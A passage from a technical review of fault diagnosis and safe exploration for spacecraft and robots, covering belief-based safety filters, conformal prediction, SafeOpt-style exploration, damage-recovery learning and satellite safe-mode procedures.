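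To make the method less dependent on its list of faults, Ragan proposes replacing the list with ranges of possible faults or combining s-FEAST with methods that learn unknown dynamics. He also notes that s-FEAST will fail if the craft can no longer observe or control something essential to its safety, a problem that no choice of test action can solve.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), a later paper from the same Caltech group, describes a way to diagnose faults in a robot's perception, such as errors in how it interprets sensor data, without extra sensors. The method predicts how a set of reliability tests would turn out under each possible fault, compares the predictions with the actual results, and updates its belief about the faults. The active version uses tree search to choose control inputs that make the tests more informative.

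An independent group, Ni, Ornik and colleagues (2026), has since addressed both diagnosis and safety in another way in *Safe, Real-Time Active Model Discrimination and Fault Diagnosis for Nonlinear Systems*. They calculate intervals that contain every state and every reading possible under each fault. Their planner looks for a feedback policy that keeps all the state intervals clear of obstacles, and it penalizes any overlap between the reading intervals of different faults. After each reading, it removes the faults that no longer fit and can plan again.

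Their method took less than 50 milliseconds with up to 11 fault modes. In hardware tests, a wheeled robot distinguished a sensor fault from an actuator fault in 5 seconds while avoiding an obstacle, and a four-legged robot diagnosed its fault in 2 seconds. The times are not directly comparable with those of s-FEAST, which considered 40 hypotheses on a different vehicle and ran on a much slower type of processor.

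The two methods also define safety differently. Like Massa and Paulson, Ni and colleagues require the vehicle to be safe under every listed fault, and their method needs firm bounds on all disturbances and measurement errors. If no policy is safe under every listed fault, their planner has no guaranteed option. s-FEAST can still choose an action, but without a guarantee of 90% safety.

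## Separate controllers for safety and for information

s-FEAST looks for safe and informative actions in a single tree search. Vahs and colleagues argue that this combines two jobs with conflicting time scales. To avoid an obstacle, a vehicle may have to correct its motion many times a second. To gain information, it may have to plan many seconds ahead, for instance to reach a place where its sensors work better. A search with short time steps reacts quickly but can't look far ahead in the time available. A search with long steps looks further, but the vehicle can get into danger between steps. The robot that ran s-FEAST chose a new action every 1.3 seconds, and a craft closing at 1 m/s travels 1.3 m in that time.

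Engineers often divide such work into layers, with a slow planner above a fast controller. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division for a spacecraft that captures a tumbling satellite. The spacecraft's position, orientation and robot arm each have a safety filter, and each filter treats the previous filter's corrected commands as known. In simulation, the filters ran efficiently and kept the operation safe at various tumbling rates. A hidden thruster fault could undermine this arrangement because the corrected commands would no longer produce the expected motion.

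The system that Vahs and colleagues built is for a robot that doesn't know its own position. It has three layers:

- A *reference controller* steers the robot's average estimated position towards the goal and ignores uncertainty.
- An *information controller* changes that action as little as possible while making the belief more precise.
- A *safety filter* changes the result as little as needed to keep the robot safe.

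### Making the belief precise enough

The information controller needs a measure of how imprecise the belief is. Vahs and colleagues represent the belief with particles, and the usual entropy estimate fails because resampling gives every particle the same weight. For 2,000 particles, the estimate is then always about 7.6, whether the particles lie close together or far apart.

They therefore use *conformal prediction*, which turns a set of random samples into a bound on one further value without assuming any particular distribution. Suppose that k samples and the further value come independently from the same distribution. The further value is then equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it is no larger than the r-th smallest sample is therefore at least r ÷ (k + 1). For a probability of at least 1 − δ, the rank has to be

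r = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 999 samples and δ = 10%, the bound is the 900th smallest sample. With δ = 1%, the method needs at least 99 samples, because with fewer the required rank would exceed the number of samples.

Here the particles are the samples and the robot's true position is the further value. The software measures each particle's distance from the average position and draws a circle around that average, using the r-th smallest distance as the radius. The circle contains the true position with probability at least 1 − δ, and the belief is precise enough once the circle is small enough.

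In control theory, a *Lyapunov function* measures how far a system is from its goal, and a suitable controller can always make it fall. A *belief Lyapunov function* W(b) does the same for a belief. It is positive while the belief is too imprecise and zero or negative once it is precise enough. In between, at least one action must satisfy

average W after the next measurement ≤ c · W(b)

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The information controller picks the action closest to the reference action that meets this condition. Like persistent excitation, the condition demands a rate of learning, but it lapses once the belief is precise enough.

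Such a function is hard to write down for thousands of particles, so Vahs and colleagues train a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties in simulation. The penalty at each step grows with the imprecision of the belief, and the network learns to predict the total future penalty. They prove that the exact minimum of this total is a Lyapunov function if it stays below a certain size. The trained network only approximates that minimum. In a test with two particles, the network's function fell as required in 98.2% of cases, and every simulated belief still became precise enough.

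The same network works for a new goal, but a new environment requires new training. For fault diagnosis, the training would have to include every fault on the list, since each one changes how the craft responds to commands. The circle would also need a replacement, such as entropy over the list of hypotheses, because the average of "left thruster dead" and "right thruster dead" is not a fault.

### A filter that keeps most of the belief safe

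Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, had already applied barrier functions to beliefs from Kalman filters. Their filter ran at up to 1,000 times a second and was demonstrated on a quadrotor, but it limited the risk only at each separate instant. The 2026 filter covers the whole interval between two measurements. It repeats four steps:

1. It moves every particle according to the motion model, with separate random noise for each.
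2. It records each particle's smallest safety margin since the last measurement.
3. It ranks the particles by that margin and keeps the safest p, where p is (N + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up and N is the number of particles.
4. It finds the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition for all p particles.

The last step is a small quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly even with thousands of particles. If all p particles stay safe, conformal prediction implies the robot stays safe throughout the interval with probability at least 1 − δ. Over M measurement intervals, the probability is at least (1 − δ)^M.

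This guarantee assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief and that the barrier function would work if the state were known. It also assumes that the program in step 4 always has a solution and that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. The last assumption is doubtful when the measurement is a test. The risk before a measurement is the average of the risks after all possible readings, so if some readings lower the risk, others must raise it. A belief that barely meets a 90% limit will therefore break it after some readings, unless the measurement gives no information about safety.

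The proof also has a gap, because conformal prediction treats the true state as one more random sample, but the filter chooses its action to suit the particles. The action may therefore suit them slightly better than it suits the true state. With thousands of particles and only one or two control inputs, the difference should be small.

Vahs and colleagues give the risk allowed in each interval as 1 − δ^(1/M), which lacks a term. The correct formula is the earlier one for independent steps, 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M). For a total risk of 10% over 50 measurements, the correct formula allows 0.21% per interval. The printed one allows 4.5%, which lowers the guaranteed probability of a safe run from 90% to 10%.

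### The simulations

In the first task, the robot moves along a line and doesn't know where it starts. It has to stop near the centre without entering a forbidden region at one end, and its sensor is most accurate at the edge of that region. In the second task, the robot moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna, with noise that varies from place to place. In both tasks it has to move away from the goal to find out where it is.

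Vahs and colleagues compared the layers with two tree-search planners, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, which Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022) introduced in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*. Each entry below gives the proportions of 100 runs in which the robot reached the goal, stayed safe, and did both.

| Controller | First task: goal / safe / both | Second task: goal / safe / both |
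|---|---|---|
| Reference controller alone | 51% / 100% / 51% | 53% / 37% / 33% |
| Reference and safety filter | 51% / 100% / 51% | 5% / 98% / 5% |
| Reference and information controller | 100% / 3% / 3% | 97% / 41% / 40% |
| All three layers | 99% / 100% / 99% | 95% / 98% / 95% |
| CPOMCPOW, 1-second steps | 72% / 69% / 40% | not reported |
| CPOMCPOW, 0.1-second steps | 52% / 86% / 47% | 0% / 100% / 0% |
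| CPFT-DPW, 1-second steps | 90% / 35% / 35% | not reported |
| CPFT-DPW, 0.1-second steps | 66% / 79% / 56% | 0% / 99% / 0% |

The robot needs both the information controller and the filter. Without the filter, it entered the forbidden region in 97% of runs of the first task, because the best measurements were at the region's edge. In the second task, a robot without the information controller almost always stayed safe but rarely reached the goal.

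The tree-search results support the argument about time scales. In the first task, shorter steps made both planners safer but less likely to reach the goal. The results are weaker evidence about which design is better, because the planners maximised a reward for being close to the goal while keeping an expected cost within a budget, whereas the filter limits the probability of entering the forbidden region. The layered system also had a network trained for each environment. Vahs and colleagues cite planners that limit the probability of a violation directly but did not test them. They also did not test the remedy for short-sighted planning that *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) proposes for this family of planners.

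The hidden quantity in both tasks is the robot's position. The effects of the robot's commands are known exactly, and it can stand still while it decides what to do. Neither is true of a drifting craft with a hidden fault, so these success rates don't carry over to fault diagnosis.

The robot was also safer in the first two tasks than the theory guarantees. Vahs and colleagues set the filter to 99% safety per interval, which guarantees only about a 60% chance of staying safe over 50 measurements. In a third task, where the robot could find its position only by bumping into walls, they lowered the setting to 90% because the robot would not move otherwise. That setting guarantees only a 0.5% chance of staying safe over the 50 measurements of a ten-second run.

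In practice, the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs of the third task, depending on how quickly the information controller had to make the belief more precise. In one comparison, requiring a slower rate shortened the average path from 7.1 m to 4.2 m but lowered the proportion of safe runs from 97% to 88%. The safety filter had the same setting in both cases, so safety still depended on the information controller above it.

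### The floating robot

Vahs and colleagues also tested the system on a robot that floats on air bearings, like the one Ragan used. In the test scenario, the robot's cameras had failed and it had to reach a repair station. It had a map but not its position on the map, and it detected bumps against the walls with an inertial sensor. A motion-capture system supplied its velocity, with added noise. The filter used 8,000 particles and ran 50 times a second, while the information controller ran ten times a second.

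In one run, the robot had to pass through a narrow corridor. It bumped into the top wall after 12 seconds, which made its belief precise enough for it to enter the corridor safely. After passing through, it bumped into a wall again to make sure it could stop at the station. In another test, the robot started from two different places with the same initial belief. It needed one bump from the first place and two more from the second.

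These runs show that the layers can work together in real time and that a network trained only in simulation can work on a physical robot. Vahs and colleagues give no success rate for the runs. The camera failure gave the robot a reason to seek information, but the runs did not involve diagnosis, because the software did not have to infer that the cameras had failed.

### When the controllers conflict

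The safety filter may block an action every time the information controller proposes it. In one simulation of the third task, the robot bumped into the right-hand wall, and its belief split into several clusters. The upper layers commanded it to move up and to the right. This would have taken a large part of the belief through the forbidden region, so the filter held the robot still until time ran out.

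As a remedy, Vahs and colleagues monitor the Lyapunov function. If the function stops falling for more than a second, the information controller ignores the goal and takes the action that should reduce it most. This freed the robot in their example, but they acknowledge that it may not resolve every conflict. The filter might block the new action too.

The safety and information conditions could have gone into one optimisation problem, so that any action it found would satisfy both. They are handled separately because the safety filter has to run faster than the information controller. A combined problem would also have no solution if no action were both safe and informative enough.

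When the two controllers conflict, a robot that can stand still only loses time, but a drifting craft keeps moving towards the obstacle while the safety filter blocks its brake tests. After a few seconds, it no longer has room to turn away.

### Adding the fault to the belief

The filter could account for hidden faults if each particle included a fault as well as a physical state. For a given fault, the craft's motion still depends linearly on the command, so step 4 would remain a quadratic program. Each particle would need a barrier function that reflects what the craft can still do with its fault.

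This would protect the craft only partly, because the filter may ignore the least safe particles. With 999 particles and a 90% limit, it ignores 99. If the probability that the brakes are dead is 8%, only about 80 particles represent that fault, so the filter could ignore them all and allow an approach that is fatal if the brakes are dead. Resampling could also remove every particle with a rare fault, and no later reading could restore it. A marginalised filter avoids this because it keeps a separate estimate for each hypothesis.

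*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (2024) applies barrier functions to sensor faults and attacks. In a simulated rendezvous, the approaching spacecraft kept a safe distance from its target, while one with a baseline controller did not. Actuator faults pose a further problem because the filter has to correct the motion with thrusters that may have failed.

### What each design can find

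A filter can't make up for missing information. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove this for any action that is safe under one hypothesis and unsafe under another:

P(approve it when unsafe) + P(refuse it when safe) + T ≥ 1

T is the *total variation distance* between the data that the two hypotheses predict. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. While the drifting craft coasts, the predicted data are the same for healthy and dead brakes, so T is 0. A filter that approves the use of dead brakes at most 1% of the time must then refuse the use of working brakes at least 99% of the time. One brake pulse raises T to 0.68, so the rates of these two errors must add up to at least 32%. After two pulses, the minimum is 16%.

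The theorem doesn't require the craft to diagnose its brakes. Wan and colleagues point out that a filter can limit its approval to actions that are safe under both hypotheses, such as a sidestep that doesn't use the brakes. If no such action exists, the filter can switch to a backup controller that engineers have certified separately.

A joint planner can find safe plans that depend on what a test will reveal. Suppose a craft has one of two faults, and must turn left to avoid an obstacle if it has the first fault or right if it has the second. Either turn needs 5 m, and a two-second test would show which fault it has. At 10 m from the obstacle, a safety filter can approve coasting because the craft still has room for the correct turn. Closer in, the safety constraints require a left turn for one fault and a right turn for the other, so the filter has no solution. A planner that considers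 both possible test results would run the test at 10 m and turn the correct way with 8 m left. A separate information controller might also run the test in time, but its required rate of learning does not depend on this deadline.

*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* deals with a hidden quantity that stays constant, like a fault, and notes that earlier work on belief barrier functions omits such quantities. In simulation, its robot arm inserted an object into a partly filled slot in 82% of trials, compared with 50% for a planner that used a single estimate and a chance constraint. But the planner evaluates each plan using the current belief and doesn't simulate future readings, so it doesn't value a test for the information it would provide.

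A filter handles fast-developing danger better than a tree search because it can respond to a disturbance within a fraction of a second, while the search is still choosing its next action. The filter also doesn't rely on a limited number of simulations, which may miss the dangerous case.

Wan and colleagues show that a filter's guarantee also holds when the planner is changed, but only if the filter certifies a whole set of actions at once and the planner cannot bypass it. Testing proposed actions one at a time is not enough. If each unsafe action has an independent 5% chance of passing, a planner that proposes ten of them will get at least one through about 40% of the time. A barrier filter avoids this problem because its constraints define a set of permitted actions. Engineers can then replace the planner without repeating the safety analysis, although a worse planner may trigger the filter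 more often.

Some designs combine the two approaches. *SHARP* (2021) gives the planner a model of the safety filter, so the planner can predict when the filter would override it and choose a more efficient route. *SHARP* concerns robots near people, but the same idea could stop a diagnostic planner from relying on tests that the filter will block.

The filter itself can also account for future learning. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, notes that ordinary filters treat uncertainty as fixed, which makes them too cautious. Hu uses a filter that predicts how the belief will change and stops guarding against hypotheses once they become improbable, so it can approve an action that is safe only because the next readings will arrive in time.

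The filter may rule out the true hypothesis. In Hu's simulations of a car and a pedestrian, an adversarial pedestrian learned to move in ways that kept the car uncertain. Hu therefore used conformal prediction to certify the filter only where its inferences should be reliable. This gave a much larger certified safe region than certifying it everywhere. A fault doesn't adapt to deceive the software, so diagnosis should be easier in that respect, but the filter's list of possible faults would still have to include the true one.

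## Safe exploration when the fault is not on the list

Most of the methods described so far choose among faults that engineers listed in advance. If the true fault is missing, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed faults, and the result can look like a confident diagnosis.

Suppose the drifting craft's brakes have half their strength, but the software considers only healthy brakes and dead ones. A pulse then slows the craft by 0.25 m/s on average, halfway between the two predictions, so only noise moves the software's belief towards one or the other. These random steps add up and carry the belief away from 50%. After two pulses, the software on about 30% of such craft would give more than 95% probability to one of the two wrong answers. If the software stops testing once either probability passes 95%, it is certain to give a wrong answer eventually, on average after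 four or five pulses. With brakes at 70% of their strength, the readings are closer on average to the healthy prediction, and further pulses make that wrong answer more and more likely.

Either mistake can be serious. From 1 m/s, healthy brakes stop the craft in 2 m, but half-strength brakes need 4 m. If the software treats the brakes as healthy, it might start braking 3 m from the obstacle, and the craft would hit it at 0.5 m/s. If the software treats the brakes as dead, it would not use them, even though they could have stopped the craft with 6 m to spare.

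### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

The probabilities can't reveal a missing fault, because they only compare the hypotheses with each other. The software also has to check whether any hypothesis predicts well enough on its own. The test that Kong and colleagues use to reject hypotheses does this by averaging the squared prediction errors over a window of N readings:

χ̄² = (1 ÷ N) Σ eᵢᵀ Sᵢ⁻¹ eᵢ

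where e is the error in a prediction and S is the covariance that the hypothesis implies for it. With one sensor and a correct hypothesis, the average is about 1, and the software rejects a hypothesis whose average is improbably far from that.

With half-strength brakes, the average is about 2 under both hypotheses. Noise contributes 1, and the constant error of 0.25 m/s, which is one standard deviation, contributes another 1. But with few readings, the average varies too much for the test to detect the error. It would reject both hypotheses only about 1% of the time after two pulses, 40% after 20 and just over 80% after 40.

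A test of the plain average error would work better here, because a wrong brake strength always pushes the error in the same direction. It would reject both hypotheses about 70% of the time after nine pulses and 99% after 20. The squared test is still useful for errors that change direction, so the software could run both, though neither test helps a craft with room for only two pulses.

A stricter test detects sooner that a fault is not on the list, but it also rejects the true fault more often when it is listed. In water-tank simulations by Kong and colleagues, raising the false rejection rate from 5% to 10% doubled the upper limit on wrong diagnoses to 8% for the version of the algorithm without the belief reset.

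Their guarantee assumes that the missing fault behaves differently from every listed one. If it behaves almost identically to a listed fault, they consider it reasonable to name that fault. That makes sense when both faults need the same response, but near an obstacle a small difference can matter. Software that mistakes brakes at 50% for brakes at 60% will plan to stop in 3.3 m when stopping actually takes 4 m.

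Rejecting every hypothesis shows that the model is wrong, but not what the craft can still do. One remedy is to replace the list of hypotheses with an estimate of the brakes' strength, as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two pulses slow the craft by 0.44 m/s on average. Software with only two hypotheses then assigns a 95% probability to the brakes being healthy. Software that estimates their strength puts it at 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The brakes could plausibly have only a fifth of their strength, so the craft should turn away. However, this method covers only faults that change the brakes' strength, and not a thruster that fires late or pushes in the wrong direction.

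### Staying where return is possible

*Safe exploration* means learning unknown dynamics while staying within safety limits. The software learns directly how the vehicle responds to commands, so it doesn't need to identify a fault.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most exploration algorithms assume *ergodicity*, which means that the system can get from any state to any other. No mistake is then final. A crashed helicopter violates this assumption. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

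average over the belief of P(the vehicle gets home from wherever exploration stops) ≥ δ

The same return policy has to work across the vehicle's whole belief. In one of the paper's examples, two models of the world are equally likely, and the way home goes through a different place in each. A way home certainly exists, but the vehicle doesn't know which one to take, so setting out is unsafe. A craft that must turn left under one fault and right under another has the same problem.

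Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do this efficiently in every case. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. This condition replaces the uncertain dynamics with their average and subtracts a penalty wherever an action's outcome is uncertain.

In a simulated test, a rover mapped a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. With no safety condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the entropy of the map by only 3,214 over 15,000 steps. When it had to keep at least a 98% chance of being able to return (δ = 0.98), the reduction was 7,680, because a stranded rover learns little more. Lowering δ to 0.70 increased the reduction to 35,975, but that setting allows a 30% chance that the rover cannot return.

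### Enlarging a safe region from its edge

A different approach starts from a few actions that engineers already trust and extends the safe region step by step. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind. SafeOpt chooses among decisions x, each with an unknown value f(x) that must not fall below a threshold h.

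SafeOpt models f with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth functions. From the decisions already tested, the process predicts the value of every other decision and how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It computes a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) for each decision, and never lets a new measurement widen the interval between them.
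2. It extends the safe region, using the formula below.
3. It finds the *expanders*, which are safe decisions that might certify new ones if their values turned out to be as high as u(x).
4. It finds the *maximisers*, which are safe decisions that might still be the best.
5. It tests the expander or maximiser with the widest interval and returns to step 1.

The safe region after t rounds is

Sₜ = all x′ for which ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in Sₜ₋₁

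where d(x, x′) is the distance between two decisions and L is the fastest rate at which f can change. A decision is safe if it lies so close to a certified one that the value could not have fallen to the threshold in between.

For example, suppose engineers want to find out how long a craft can fire two side thrusters together. The thrusters are slightly unequal, so each second of firing adds 1.2 degrees per second of spin, but the software isn't given this rate. The spin must not exceed 5 degrees per second, and f(x) is the margin left after a burn of x seconds, with h set to zero. The engineers assume that L = 2 and that a one-second burn is safe. For simplicity, suppose each lower bound is 0.3 below the true margin and the software uses only the burn it has just tested.

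| Burn tested | True margin | Lower bound | Longest burn certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | 3.80°/s | 3.50°/s | 1.00 + 3.50 ÷ 2 = 2.75 s |
| 2.75 s | 1.70°/s | 1.40°/s | 2.75 + 1.40 ÷ 2 = 3.45 s |
| 3.45 s | 0.86°/s | 0.56°/s | 3.45 + 0.56 ÷ 2 = 3.73 s |

The certified burn keeps growing towards 3.92 seconds, just short of the true limit of 4.17 seconds. The gap remains because the measurements are uncertain.

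Sui and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, every test is safe and the algorithm gets close to the best decision it can reach safely. The algorithm can't reach a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe gap. In the original version, f is also the quantity to maximise, but Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separate performance from safety and allow several safety limits. They used this version to tune the controller of a real quadrotor.

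SafeOpt treats each test as a separate experiment, so the craft in the example has to stop spinning before each new burn. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) removes this restriction by combining Gaussian-process bounds with a requirement that the system be able to return. On a simulated 120 m by 70 m area of Mars, the method explored more than 80% of the terrain the rover could safely reach. A version without the return requirement soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.

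### Learning a model while keeping a way back

Predictive control can learn while the vehicle keeps moving, as long as every plan leaves a way back to safety. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) tested such a method on an eight-thruster robot floating on a slightly tilted granite table. The robot first followed a short trajectory that used almost no thrust, which was enough to infer the tilt. This is a sensible first test for an unknown push, but it can't detect a dead thruster.

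*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the strongest recent guarantees. Its planner keeps every dynamics model that still fits the data. Each plan must respect the limits and end in a known safe set under all of these models. It must also visit a state where the predictions are still uncertain under at least one of them. The vehicle then either follows the path that this model predicts and takes a measurement at that state, or departs from the path, which is also informative.

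Prajapat and colleagues prove that the planner learns the dynamics to within a chosen tolerance in finite time, as far as the noise allows. With high probability the vehicle stays safe throughout, and nobody has to reset it to a starting position. It must always be able to return to the safe set, but it doesn't have to do so. They demonstrate the method on car racing and on drone flight with unknown aerodynamic effects. Like SafeOpt, the planner can't discover safe manoeuvres reachable only through unsafe ones.

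Two papers from 2026 tie exploration more closely to the task. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* presents a method that encourages the controller to collect data where its uncertainty exceeds a set tolerance, while still pursuing its main objective. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* argues that learning a model and enlarging the safe zone are not separate tasks.

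### What a sudden fault does to the premises

All of these guarantees require a safe starting point. Most also require a limit on how abruptly the dynamics can vary, and require the dynamics to stay the same during learning. A sudden fault can violate all three conditions.

Suppose the software certifies burns of up to 2.75 seconds while both side thrusters are working, and then one fails. Each second of firing now adds 4 degrees per second of spin, so a certified 2.75-second burn produces 11 degrees per second, more than twice the limit.

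Starting again from the one-second burn doesn't solve the problem. That burn still leaves a margin of 1 degree per second, so its lower bound is 0.7 and the formula certifies burns of up to 1.35 seconds. But a 1.35-second burn produces 5.4 degrees per second, which exceeds the limit of 5. The formula fails because it assumes that an extra second of firing adds at most 2 degrees per second. If the fault had raised the true rate to 6, even the one-second burn would have been unsafe.

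#### The starting region and the smoothness limit

Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest taking the first safe settings from a simulation or from knowledge of the system, but both may be inaccurate for a damaged vehicle. More recent methods still need initial safe settings. For example, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) assumes a non-empty initial safe set.

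The smoothness limit is a problem even without a fault. Besides L, SafeOpt needs an upper limit on the function's norm, a number that measures how complicated the function is. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found in experiments that setting this limit too low can easily lead to unsafe tests, while setting it too high can stop exploration altogether. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) adds that engineers currently cannot derive a valid limit from what they typically know about a system, and concludes that nobody can ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice while they depend on it. The method of Prajapat and colleagues also depends on such a limit.

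Choosing a larger L protects against more faults but slows learning. With L = 7, the first test of the healthy thrusters would have certified burns of up to 1.5 instead of 2.75 seconds.

#### Dynamics that change

Several methods allow for change over time. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) notes that SafeOpt-type methods assume that safe decisions remain safe, and extends one of them to changing conditions. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) includes time in the Gaussian process, but describes safe optimisation under change as under-explored. A model of gradual change can't predict when a thruster will fail.

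*Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter that updates its model during flight. A 38-gram quadrotor using the filter kept a safe distance from an obstacle in an 18 km/h wind. This is good evidence that a filter can adapt to a strong disturbance, but the wind did not disable the motors, so the test does not show whether the filter can adapt to a motor failure.

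*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) addresses the case where the safety filter can no longer certify any command, which a fault could easily cause. The controller then tries commands that might be safe and uses the results to improve its model. Under the paper's assumptions, the filter can always certify a command again before the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set. For a craft near an obstacle, this is more useful than a filter that has no solution, but the guarantee depends on valid confidence bounds.

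#### Combining exploration with fault estimation

Ragan suggests adding exploration methods to s-FEAST to cover faults missing from its list. These methods assume that the sensors reveal the full state, which a sensor fault would make false. Naveed and colleagues make the same assumption, and also require the unknown parameters to stay constant and lie within a known range. A thruster's loss of strength would meet those two requirements only if it happened before the learning began.

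None of these methods explores safely while estimating an unlisted fault with sensors that may also be faulty. The problem is hard even with healthy sensors. *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (2026) surveys methods that learn, perform well and respect safety limits at once. It finds that this remains challenging without informative initial data or a known safe set and stabilising controller. A damaged craft may have none of these.

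### Learning to move again after damage

Some roboticists skip the diagnosis and let a damaged robot search for a movement that still works. An influential early method, Intelligent Trial and Error, uses a simulation of the intact robot to build a library of different behaviours. Once damaged, the robot tries promising behaviours and updates its predictions after each one. A damaged six-legged robot found a new gait in about a dozen trials, which took less than two minutes.

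The method has no safety limits, so a trial can damage the robot further. Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, added them. They considered SafeOpt-type methods but judged that a safe starting set is hard to estimate when the damage is unknown. Instead, their algorithm picks the behaviour with the highest value of

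expected improvement × probability of meeting every safety limit

They tested it on a simulated iCub, a humanoid robot that costs about €250,000. The robot had to crawl as fast as possible with locked or bent joints while keeping its total contact force with the ground below a limit. They tested four kinds of damage, using four libraries of about 1,500 behaviours for each. They ran each algorithm 20 times per library, with 30 trials per run.

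Without safety limits, the median run had about 29 unsafe trials out of 30. With the limits, the median number of unsafe trials was below 10 for three kinds of damage and 14 for the fourth. The algorithm also found faster safe gaits, though for one kind of damage the difference was not statistically significant.

This is a large improvement, but in the worst case nearly half of the trials still broke the limit. The formula makes unsafe trials less likely but does not rule them out. A behaviour with a 30% chance of being safe scores higher than a certainly safe one if its expected improvement is more than 3.3 times as large. This may be acceptable if breaking the limit only adds wear, but not if it causes a collision.

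*Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) removed the need to return the robot to a starting position after each trial, and tested the method on a real six-legged robot. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), a real robot learned its own library of skills. After leg damage, it outperformed a robot using a rival learning method in every case except damage to the back right leg, but each result comes from only two runs. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) needs no prior training because it searches for a new gait in a fast simulation of the damaged body.

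In *Nine Trials to Recover* (October 2026), Zhang simulated soft robots made of small blocks, with a fifth of their actuators stuck. The software had nine trials to find a new gait and no library to draw on. Zhang tested each of 75 new robot bodies with two sets of stuck actuators and scored the worse result. By that measure, 69 bodies improved. Where the damage had slowed the robot, the new gaits recovered 66% of the lost performance overall.

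If no trial helps, the robot goes back to its old gait, but Zhang stresses that this doesn't make the trials themselves safe. As a further check, Zhang accepted a new gait only if it stretched the body no more than the old one. The robots then kept only 48.7% of the average gain, so about half of the benefit came from gaits that stretched the body more.

Short trials have another weakness, because a gait may work for a second and then fail. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, addresses this by predicting how each gait will perform over a longer period and ranking gaits by cautious estimates. Kim tested the method on a simulated six-legged robot in 108 tasks with one leg missing, broken or locked. Very poor final gaits were 27.8 percentage points less common than with a search modelled on Intelligent Trial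 and Error, and 17.6 points less common than with no adaptation. Average quality during the recovery was not clearly better than with no adaptation, so most of the benefit came after the trials. Kim does not claim a formal safety guarantee.

Both studies still need a diagnosis. Zhang specifies which actuators failed, and Kim's method uses the type of damage and the affected leg to make its predictions. Kim tested the method on legs that were not in the training data, but with the same three kinds of damage, so it still depends on a list of faults.

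The drifting craft also has less time than a walking robot, which can often continue after a bad trial. Ten of Kim's trials take up to 22.5 seconds, more than twice as long as the craft has before it hits the obstacle.

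## Fault diagnosis on spacecraft in service

Spacecraft in service seldom choose their own tests. Onboard software compares readings with set limits and applies responses that engineers prepared before launch. If these don't solve the problem, the craft enters safe mode and people on the ground look for the fault. Chanthery, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures*, describe a typical scheme for satellites, with five levels of fault:

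| Level | Sign of the fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A device detects a fault and corrects it | The satellite carries on |
| 1 | A device detects a fault that the onboard computer has to deal with | The computer usually switches to a spare, and the satellite carries on |
| 2 | The attitude and orbit sensors give inconsistent readings | Safe mode |
| 3 | A fault in the onboard software sets off an alarm | Restart, sometimes on another computer, and safe mode |
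| 4 | A major external alarm, such as a weak battery or too fast a spin | Safe mode |

At levels 0 and 1 the faulty device is fairly obvious. At the higher levels the cause is usually unknown, so the software reconfigures the whole satellite, which can interrupt its work for several hours to several days. Operators then improvise a diagnosis, typically by switching off one piece of equipment after another. This is already active diagnosis, but people choose the tests and send the commands.

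Putting a satellite in safe mode while engineers study the data works well in a clear orbit, where a collision is unlikely. Near an obstacle, safe mode can be useless, because switching off equipment does not stop the craft moving. At 1 m/s, it drifts 3.6 km in an hour.

Waiting for help can use up too much of a mission even when there is no risk of collision. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposed battery-powered lander on Jupiter's moon Europa that might be able to contact Earth for only about 40 hours of each 85-hour orbit. If it entered safe mode as contact ended, it could use up 45 hours of its short life before anyone could help.

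### Starliner's approach to the space station

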